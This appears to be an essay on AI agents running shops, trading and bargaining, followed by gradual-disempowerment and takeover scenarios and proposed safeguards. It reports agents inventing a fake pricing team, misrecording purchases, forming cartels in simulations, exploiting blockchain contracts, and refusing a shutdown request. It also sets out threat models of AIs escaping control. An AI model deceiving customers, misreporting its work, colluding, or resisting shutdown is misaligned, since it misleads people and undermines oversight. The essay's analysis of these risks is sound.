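On 6 May 2010 an investment firm began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The two US regulators of shares and futures describe what followed in their official account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the first contracts and soon tried to sell them. In one 14-second period they traded over 27,000 contracts, mostly with each other, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200.

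This trading raised the volume without bringing in new buyers, so the selling program sold faster. If volume rises from 10,000 contracts a minute to 50,000, a rule to sell 9% of volume raises sales from 900 contracts a minute to 4,500. The price fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes. A safeguard at the exchange then paused futures trading for five seconds, and the price began to recover. Over 20,000 trades in individual shares were made at prices more than 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier, and some shares sold for a penny. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

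Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in *The Flash Crash*, used records that identified every trader in the futures market. They found that the most active high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern as the price fell. These traders normally hold small positions for a short time, so they would not have absorbed a sale of that size. An earlier draft of the paper concluded that their response had made the price swings worse. Both findings can be true, because the traders' usual pattern could have worsened the swings under unusual market conditions.

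A person chose the size of the sale and the 9% rule, but the program controlled how fast it sold. It completed the sale in about 20 minutes. The same firm had earlier made a sale of this size partly by hand, using programs that also considered price and time, and that sale took more than five hours. Staff could have stopped the program, but they had only minutes to realise that they should.

The selling program had no strategy for profiting from the crash, but another program in the same market had a dishonest purpose. Its user, Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, pleaded guilty in 2016 to fraud and to spoofing, which is placing orders with the intention of cancelling them. US authorities said his program was running on the day of the crash, though researchers disagree about how much it contributed. Sarao had wanted software that could spoof, so the program did not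 develop this form of manipulation on its own.

At the trading firm Knight Capital, a program made trading decisions that nobody had meant to delegate to it. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the firm, a technician installed new software on seven of eight servers but not the eighth. On 1 August 2012, incoming orders activated an old function on that server. The function no longer registered when an order was complete, so it kept buying and selling. Within 45 minutes, it made more than 4 million trades in response to 212 customer orders, and Knight lost over $460 million.

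Knight's staff had the authority to stop the program but did not know what was wrong. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent 97 emails that mentioned the error, and nobody acted on them. While searching for the cause, staff removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old function there too. Knight was losing about $10 million a minute, so five minutes of confusion cost about $50 million. This is an extreme case of the problem with speed that Wiener warned about. The program exploited no one, and the traders on the other side of its orders profited from its mistakes.

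### An office shop that customers could talk into anything

A language-model agent can also lose money slowly, over many conversations. In 2025 Anthropic put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in its San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers' messages. Staff from Andon Labs filled the shelves and, without the agent's knowledge, acted as its wholesaler.

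Claudius passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drink that cost $15 online, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. It offered employees a 25% discount although nearly all its customers were employees. When an employee pointed this out, Claudius announced a plan to end discounts, then brought them back within days. Anthropic had formal authority over the shop and Claudius set the prices, but customers had much of the real authority because they could talk Claudius into almost any price.

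Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven vending machines run by AI agents in the offices of AI and related companies. The machines had sold more than $14,000 of goods, but none of the agents had made a meaningful profit, even though Andon Labs regularly intervened. One agent offered $50 of store credit for $1. A customer asked for a thousand of these, or $50,000 of credit for $1,000, and then paid the $1,000 out of the credit. The agent also agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. After someone questioned its finances, it asked Andon Labs for guidance and cancelled orders from the promotion, so most of the loss was never realized.

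Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase of the office shop, in which newer models and better tools largely eliminated loss-making weeks. One of the most useful changes was making Claudius check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Appointing a second agent as chief executive to control Claudius's spending was less useful. This agent approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents ran on the same model and tended to miss similar problems, so the approval step added little protection.

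The pair also agreed to fix a price in advance for a large delivery of onions, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. On another occasion, an employee invented votes in a poll to choose a name for the chief executive, and Claudius announced that a member of staff had become chief executive. People could correct these mistakes easily because they read the agents' messages and Claudius could not pay for anything without asking a human.

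Anthropic then lent the agent to reporters at the Wall Street Journal, who set out to trick it. According to an extract in NextDraft's *Bottom of the News*, the agent gave away nearly all its stock within days. Stern (2025), in *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine*, reported a loss of hundreds of dollars. The free goods included a PlayStation, and the agent also ordered a live fish.

By June 2026 Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, thought that humans could hardly run the vending business better. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) also describes a test in which about 25 Fortune journalists asked an agent called Vendo to buy supplies for a conference. Vendo rejected a forged letter on hotel letterhead authorising a request. But it lost track of several orders, recorded some items as bought when they weren't, and ordered everything the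 night before the event.

One journalist asked Vendo to terminate itself and hand control back to a human, and it refused. The journalist was a user, not the owner, and an agent that shut down whenever a customer asked would be easy to sabotage. The refusal is therefore weak evidence about how Vendo would respond if Andon Labs tried to switch it off.

### A boutique and a café

Andon Labs has since moved to larger businesses. It gave Luna, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, $100,000 and a three-year lease on a San Francisco shop, and told it to make a profit. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) lists hiring, inventory, pricing and dealing with suppliers among Luna's tasks. Thirteen days in, *On Running a Real Business*, a post written in Luna's name, reported growing revenue.

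By September, $60,000 was left, according to an SFGate article quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). At that rate the remaining money would last less than eight months, although some of the early spending probably went to setting up the shop.

Accounts conflict over who runs the shop. Petersson describes businesses with no human decision-makers, while the SFGate reporter wrote that people still had to approve whatever Luna, an AI with the title of manager, decided. A shop assistant said "It's almost like I'm running the store", with an AI that has a checklist. He doesn't always obey when Luna sends him to the back room, because nobody would be left to watch the shop. He can see what is happening there and decide whether an instruction makes sense.

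*An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes a dismissal in August in which the program, Luna, had less authority than the headline suggests. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it. Andon Labs asked Luna to find the policy and assess whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended parting ways, and people at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. They had probably settled most of the matter by asking that question when they did. Petersson thought a human boss would have acted much sooner.

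The company's Stockholm café runs on Google's Gemini, through an agent called Mona. Mona obtained permits, advertised for staff and opened accounts with wholesalers, and the café passed a Swedish labour inspection. Mona was much worse at purchasing. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that it ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, as well as canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. In its first month the café took in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000. More recently, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café has fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many of those days the fees for running the model match or exceed the café's revenue.

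Neither business seems to have exploited its customers, who can easily shop elsewhere. The agents running Andon Labs' simulated vending businesses formed cartels, but Luna and Mona have no known rival agents to collude with. Luna's shop was itself exploited in one respect, since SFGate reported that the dismissed worker had charged snacks to its credit card.

### Agents that bargain for their owners

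*Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic's bargaining trial, gave people less chance to intervene than the company's shop did. Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and their agents then negotiated for a week without asking anyone to approve a deal. The 186 deals mentioned earlier were worth just over $4,000 in total. The employees met afterwards to exchange the goods, and one received the same model of snowboard he already owned.

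The company also ran three versions of the market in which nobody exchanged anything. In two of these, each person had an even chance of getting a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, which were large differences given the median price of $12. In one case, Haiku sold a broken bicycle for $38, while Opus got $65 for it from the same buyer.

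People with the weaker agent hardly noticed. They rated their deals about as fair as other people did, with average scores of 4.06 and 4.05 on a scale where 4 was balanced. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku. If nobody could tell the difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time.

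Owners can't replace a poor agent if they don't know that it is costing them money. Telling the agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices that aggressive sellers had set. Hard bargaining is not necessarily exploitation, though, and these agents were haggling over colleagues' unwanted belongings.

### Trading contests and blockchain contracts

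Language models make risky trades with real money in public contests. In the first season of *Alpha Arena*, which the company Nof1 ran in autumn 2025, six models each received $10,000 to trade cryptocurrency derivatives for about two weeks. The models chose what to trade, how much to borrow and when to sell. Qwen3 Max gained about 22% and DeepSeek about 5%. The other four lost between 31% and 63%, and GPT-5 lost the most. In a later round with US shares, an unreleased version of Grok came first.

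The first season is very weak evidence of which model trades best. The six models lost 28% on average, and their results varied widely. If all six were equally skilled and their results varied this much by luck, the winner would gain about 16% on average, not far from Qwen's 22%. The accounts were much too small to move the price of a major cryptocurrency, so the models had little opportunity to manipulate the market. The organisers could have stopped the models at any time but wanted to see what they would do alone.

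Agents have found ways to take money more directly from blockchain contracts, which are programs that hold funds and pay them out automatically. A flaw in a contract can let a stranger withdraw other people's money, and often no one can block or reverse the payment. In December 2025 Anthropic reported tests in which AI agents attacked copies of real contracts in a simulation, so nobody lost money. The agents found attacks worth $4.6 million in total on contracts that criminals had robbed after the models' training data ended.

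The agents also examined 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws and found two new flaws, worth $3,694 together. GPT-5's search cost $3,476, leaving a profit of only about $200, but the models are now more than a year old, and an attacker's profit grows as models become cheaper and more capable. Like EURISKO, the agents exploited faulty rules, but here the losses would fall on people who never entered a contest. The results show that agents can find such attacks, but because researchers told them to look, they don't show whether an agent told only to make money would try it.

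### Which cases get reported

Knight Capital's case shows that a firm can lose hundreds of millions of dollars before its staff find the fault. But published cases, however many, are a poor guide to how often such things happen, because people mostly report the surprising ones. Suppose 1,000 shops let agents set their prices, and the agent gives away the stock in 10 shops, quietly overcharges in 50, and does a good job in 940. If newspapers cover only the first 10, readers will conclude that agents are too gullible to exploit anyone, even though five times as many overcharge. Petersson said that the office vending machine had become "a bit boring" after six months, and a boring machine gets less press coverage than one that gives away a PlayStation.

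Exploitation is especially likely to go unreported because the victim may not recognise it. When Petersson asked one vending agent who made sure its prices were fair, it described a pricing team that did not exist and named four members. He knew this was false because his company had built the system, but an ordinary customer would probably have believed it. Andon Labs thinks its agents invent such things to please customers, but the same lie could help a shop overcharge them.

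The office shops also had unusual customers, who tried to trick the agents several times a day. This makes the agents look more gullible than they might be with ordinary shoppers. The builders could read almost every customer conversation and step in, which makes the agents look safer than they would be in a business where nobody checks. Andon Labs had seen no agent refuse to be shut down, but seven machines are too few to rule out a common problem. If 35% of such machines had an agent that would refuse, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none among seven.

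No human manager ran the same boutique or café with the same budget for comparison, and many new shops lose money at first. Kirilenko and colleagues had complete trading records for the day of the crash and the three days before it, so they could check whether high-frequency traders had behaved unusually. Andon Labs could run a similar check by having a person manage one of its shops for a few months.

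## Scenarios in which people cannot take the decisions back

Knight Capital eventually stopped its runaway program, RealPage agreed to change its software, and Anthropic's staff could overrule the agent in their office shop. Some researchers fear that people could permanently lose the ability to stop, change or overrule such programs, even if nobody decides to give it up.

### The argument in five steps

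The argument has several versions, but most rely on something like these premises:

1. Delegation pays. Programs make more and more decisions better or more cheaply than people do.
2. Competition punishes those who hold back. Firms and countries that keep people in charge fall behind those that don't.
3. Programs come to deal mainly with one another, too fast and on too large a scale for people to follow.
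4. People lose the knowledge and the leverage to reverse course.
5. The resulting system no longer serves people.

The conclusion needs all five premises. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the ones before it are true, should give the conclusion a chance of about 33%. At 50% each, that falls to about 3%. Economic models of delegation give some support to the claims that delegation pays and that holding back is costly in fast markets. The claims about what happens afterwards are much more speculative.

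### Three versions of the argument

In 2019, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described two early scenarios of this kind in *What failure looks like*. He doubted that a powerful, malicious system would suddenly defeat humanity. In the first scenario, machine learning makes people much better at getting what they can measure, such as fewer reported crimes, than at getting what they want, such as fewer crimes. An investor's wealth might grow on paper while her control over real resources shrinks. In the second, training produces programs that try to expand their own influence. They behave well until a crisis, such as a war, makes many of them fail at the same time.

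In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano explained why people might be unable to take back decisions they had delegated to programs. He compared mass delegation to hiring 100 billion employees. People would then have no other way to get the work done, and the system could stop anyone who tried to dismantle it, so "you're not going to be able to roll back those changes".

If people had no alternative to the programs, taking decisions back would hurt the economy, but a government with loyal human soldiers could still do it by cutting the power to data centres. Preventing this would take force, so programs, or people who profit from them, would have to control much of the police and the army. Gradual scenarios are often vague about this step, which can make them seem more peaceful than stories about a robot takeover.

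Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes a loss of control caused by competition rather than by any single person or program. Companies automate their management one after another because those that do grow faster. They trade more and more with each other, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. Board members see rising output and share prices but can't tell whether the web still serves people. Eventually the web uses up resources that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

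Critics asked why a firm whose programs do what its shareholders want couldn't join the same web, produce just as efficiently and use the proceeds for its shareholders. This is a good objection, because competition alone would cause the disaster only if looking after people were so expensive that the firms doing it fell behind, and if governments failed to make the other firms do it too. Pollution shows that this can happen, but also that laws can sometimes prevent it.

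*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the most developed of these scenarios. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because of voting and consumer choice, but more because these systems can't run without people. Firms have to pay workers, and governments can't too badly mistreat the people who pay their taxes and serve in their armies. In the United States, pay has made up about 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. If AI did most of the work, firms and governments would have less reason to look after people, even if every AI system did exactly what its operator asked.

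Korinek notes that governments, corporations and markets also developed "interests of their own". But according to Kulveit and colleagues, all of these still depended on people, and eventually collapsed if they failed to support basic human needs.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, where people stay rich but control a shrinking share of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, where they struggle to meet basic needs. Suppose a household earns €3,000 a month and spends €1,000 on food, housing and energy. If automated firms bid up the price of land and power until those necessities cost €4,000, the household can't afford them, even if entertainment has become almost free.

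Falling wages might come too late to serve as a warning. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues base on work by Korinek and Suh, wages first rise as machines take over more tasks, because people can become more valuable in the tasks that machines can't do yet. Wages collapse when few such tasks are left, but before automation is complete.

### One system that outplays the markets

In an older kind of scenario, a single system gets far ahead of everyone else and takes power quickly. The physicist Max Tegmark's 2017 book *Life 3.0* describes a secret AI that earns money online, uses it to build a media empire, and then uses the media to steer politics. Tegmark's AI works for a small group of people, but in other versions the system acts for itself. These scenarios require a system with no close rival and a way to turn its abilities into money and the money into power, but they don't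 require competition to push anyone into delegating.

A system that started with $1 million and doubled it every month would have more than $1 trillion after 20 months. But it could not keep doubling its money by trading, because large trades move prices. In the earlier example of a share that trades at 100 but is worth 112, a single informed buyer makes the most profit, 360, by buying 60 shares. A thousand times as much money would not increase that profit. The system would have to keep finding new mispriced assets, and competition among informed traders leaves few large mispricings in busy markets.

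The authorities can also take market profits back. Exchanges cancelled thousands of trades after the flash crash of 2010, and banks can freeze accounts. A system that made money from inventions or hacking would be less limited by how far its trades move prices, so those are more plausible routes to power than trading alone. But the system would still need to control people, machines or weapons to keep its wealth once a government objected.

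### Who owns the firms, and whether they can go back

Suppose an economy produces 100, of which workers receive 60 and owners 40. If programs replaced every worker, owners could receive all 100. That would be terrible for people who own nothing, but the income would still go to people. Automation alone therefore moves income from workers to owners, not to programs.

Under current law, a program generally can't own property, although Kulveit and colleagues think some AI systems may one day effectively own themselves. Even then, programs would need a long time to overtake people's wealth by saving more. Suppose programs had 1% of all wealth and reinvested their entire return of 10% a year, while people spent part of their return, so that people's wealth grew by 7% a year. The programs would own half of all wealth after about 166 years. If the growth rates were 30% and 20%, it would take 57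 years. Programs that earned higher returns would reach half sooner, but people could hire programs to invest for them.

A more realistic danger is that owners keep their shares but lose real authority over the firm. Two tests of that authority are whether they can still demand and receive a dividend, and whether they can dismiss the program that runs the business. Replacing the program with a competing one may be easy if there are several suppliers, but going back to human managers could be much harder.

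Suppose a shop run by a program can supply a shirt for €10, and a shop run by people needs €12. If competition has pushed the price close to €10, an owner who brings back human managers loses about €2 on every shirt. But if every shop brought them back at once, the price would rise to about €12 and they could all stay in business. So even if no shop can afford to do this alone, a parliament could pass a law requiring all of them to do it. Customers would pay about €2 more per shirt, and the country would need tariffs or an international agreement to stop foreign shops from undercutting its own.

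Many markets are also less harsh than this. Zara's pricing software raised clearance revenue by about 6%, and a chain that refused to use such software would earn less but could probably stay in business.

### Customers, taxes and political power

Businesses already sell a great deal to other businesses, but most of those sales eventually contribute to something that people buy. For the production web to stop serving customers, it would have to reinvest nearly everything every year, and its owners would have to accept never spending the profits, which most shareholders would object to. Critch's story becomes more plausible if a few founders or governments own most of the firms and care more about growth or military strength than about consumption.

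Losing political control is a greater concern. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by AI profits to "rentier states", which live off income such as oil revenue. These states need less from their citizens and often give them less say. Norway grew rich from oil and stayed democratic, so such income need not destroy a working democracy. But Norway still needed human soldiers, officials and workers, and a highly automated state might not.

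Redistributing AI profits would solve only part of the problem. If the government paid everyone an income from these profits, nobody would need to go hungry, but citizens would depend more on the government and the government would depend less on them. Companies can also use their profits to influence the rules. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of the tobacco industry, which spent decades influencing policy and public attitudes. Many governments eventually restricted smoking anyway, which offers some hope.

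In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. Societies in these scenarios slide towards disaster with little opposition, although people have often resisted new technologies. He criticises Ishizaki and Sugiyama's formal model, in which AI improves itself until it reaches a technological singularity, for assuming "no external disruptions" apart from limited resources. Because the model excludes strikes, bans and elections, it can't show that people would fail to use them.

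*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) includes a flowchart of gradual loss of control that runs from more capable AI, through lost jobs, to people who can't afford to survive. The flowchart suggests that much of the work of managing the risk would come late, when societies decide how to integrate AI and how to provide for people without jobs. Jedlička would expect the most conflict over those decisions.

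Some resistance has already begun. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, cites a survey in which 57% of Americans opposed the construction of a data centre in their community. This is evidence that some people would notice and object, but weaker evidence that objecting would work, since people may oppose a data centre because of their electricity bills and still delegate more decisions every year. Jedlička doesn't promise a good outcome either. He expects that the anticipation of very advanced AI could itself cause a sudden break in society, which he calls a social singularity.

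### Why the change might be slow

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, agree that AI is transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they think how quickly people and organisations change will limit AI's effects more than the technology will. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years.

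In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect adoption to lag in fields where mistakes endanger people. Factories took decades to reorganise their work around electric motors, even though the motors were available.

If they are right, people would have many chances to interrupt the five steps. A firm might hand over purchasing this year and hiring five years later, with time in between to see what went wrong. Voters could change the law, and enough experienced staff would remain to take a decision back. Farrell and Shalizi add, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), that even artificial general intelligence would not necessarily create a bureaucracy without people.

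Kapoor and colleagues also question how much agents can do. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. When they tested whether agents could carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. Running a company is open-ended too, and Andon Labs' café was still losing money in its most recent accounts.

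This is a strong argument against expecting people to lose control of the whole economy within a few years. It is weaker for decisions, such as prices, that are already numbers in a computer. About a fifth of German petrol stations appear to have adopted AI pricing software, most of them in a single summer. Agents may also get better at open-ended work, which is why Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests.

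Slow changes can also be hard to reverse. Cities took decades to rebuild around the car, and few could now do without it. Kulveit and colleagues describe a gradual process, so evidence that AI spreads slowly suggests their scenario would take longer but doesn't rule it out. Kapoor and colleagues want serious reform of institutions rather than relying on delay alone, and they call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

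### The dispute over handing over control

In gradual scenarios, people lose control without choosing to. In November 2026, AI leaders argued publicly about whether people should ever hand over control deliberately.

*Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) described a common view in San Francisco that humanity should entrust its future to a benevolent AI. One employee of a large AI company did not prefer this outcome but saw no other option once superintelligence arrives. The writer Scott Alexander, whom Teslo quoted, was more positive. If people built a godlike AI and were satisfied that it was fully aligned, he would let it "choose its own direction for itself and for humanity".

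Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, called the expectation that machines will take over a "silent consensus" and urged people to reject it. "It is consensus because people share the intuition that it is inevitable", he said in a lecture, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). OpenAI published *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), an essay based on the lecture, as his personal view.

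A week later, Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying in February that in life-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI. Amodei had also said that in many other cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. By contrast, Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI," and Sam Altman of OpenAI said, "I want people to have the agency over the future."

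Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. He wrote that people should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination" for efficiency or security, according to *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026). He opposes letting AI govern society, but thinks more independence is often desirable when an AI drives a car or designs a cancer drug. He accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products".

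The news site Axios stood by Mills's reporting. Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, reported that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with Amodei. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, did not accept Amodei's denial and cited Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports a handover. One observer's estimate is weak evidence of how common the view is.

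Amodei and Altman take similar public positions. Altman has called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea", and Amodei says that AI should answer to democratic processes. But letting AI do tasks and not govern doesn't protect against the gradual scenarios, in which nobody ever asks an AI to govern. People hand over pricing, hiring, research and legal drafting one at a time, each for a good reason, until elected leaders have little power beyond their formal authority. Executives who sincerely oppose a handover could still help bring one about by selling the products that do these tasks.

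In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers Amodei's reply consistent with his earlier statements, but thinks no AI company has a stable plan for keeping people in control. He thinks every alternative to a handover is worse, except not building superintelligent AI. This conclusion depends on the assumption that superintelligence would soon escape the kinds of limits that Kapoor and colleagues describe.

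### Keeping decisions reversible

One way to limit the damage is to stop agents from making irreversible decisions alone. *Intelligent AI Delegation* recommends stricter controls for actions such as executing a trade or deleting a database than for drafting an email. It also calls for "liability firebreaks", points in a chain of agents where either somebody accepts full responsibility or the work stops until a person approves it. Without them, agents may pass a harmful request along the chain, each complying because the request breaks no explicit rule.

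*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev et al., 2025) also discusses a proposal for separate markets where agents trade with one another behind a boundary that controls how much their dealings affect the human economy. If the boundary let through no more than $1 million a day, a faulty agent could lose only about that much before staff arrived the next morning. By contrast, Knight Capital's program lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. But an agent that can't spend much real money is less useful, so firms would press for higher limits, and competition could weaken this safeguard like any other.

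Liability makes owners count harm to other people. In the earlier shop example, a program averages 90 and a manager 70, but the program has a 1% chance of causing a loss of 3,000. If customers bear that loss, the owner delegates to the program. If she has to pay for it, the program is worth only 60 to her and she keeps the manager. Liability fails to deter her if she can't pay the full loss. A shop with only 500 to lose expects to pay just 5 on average, so the program is worth 85 and she delegates again. Compulsory insurance would fix this, provided insurers could estimate the risk.

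Lawmakers could also limit what agents may own or sign. If an agent signs a three-year supply contract, the contract can bind the firm long after the owner stops using the agent. A law could give the owner 30 days to cancel any contract that no person approved. Suppliers would probably charge more for such contracts, but firms could predict the added cost. To keep ownership with people, the law could bar programs from holding shares or land, and require every company to have human directors with the power to replace its software.

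These rules protect formal authority. Directors who don't understand the business and have nobody else to run it would seldom use their power to switch the program off. Firms would also have to keep enough skilled staff to manage without it.

### Observations that would change the odds

| Premise | More likely if | Less likely if |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation pays | Agents run open-ended businesses as profitably as people do, without correction | Supervising and repairing their work costs more than they save |
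| Competition punishes those who hold back | Firms with human managers lose customers or investors in many industries | Such firms keep their market share for years, or countries agree on common limits |
| Programs deal mainly with one another | Spending that no person approved grows much faster than the economy | Agents mostly buy things on people's instructions |
| People can't reverse course | Firms fail when they try to replace their programs, and armies need few human soldiers | Firms regularly switch programs off and carry on |
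| The system no longer serves people | Output grows while living standards fall and elections stop affecting policy | People still receive the gains through pay, dividends or taxes, and can change the rules |

Governments don't yet collect much of this information. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the amount it spends without supervision. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety organisation Apollo Research wants governments to receive reports on how far AI companies have automated their own work.

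Firms could test whether they can still take decisions back from an important program by switching it off for a day and recording what their staff can do without it. A successful day wouldn't prove that the staff could manage for a year, since they could postpone difficult work until the program was back on. But a firm that couldn't get through the day would learn that it had already lost much of its control, perhaps while it still had time to hire and train people.
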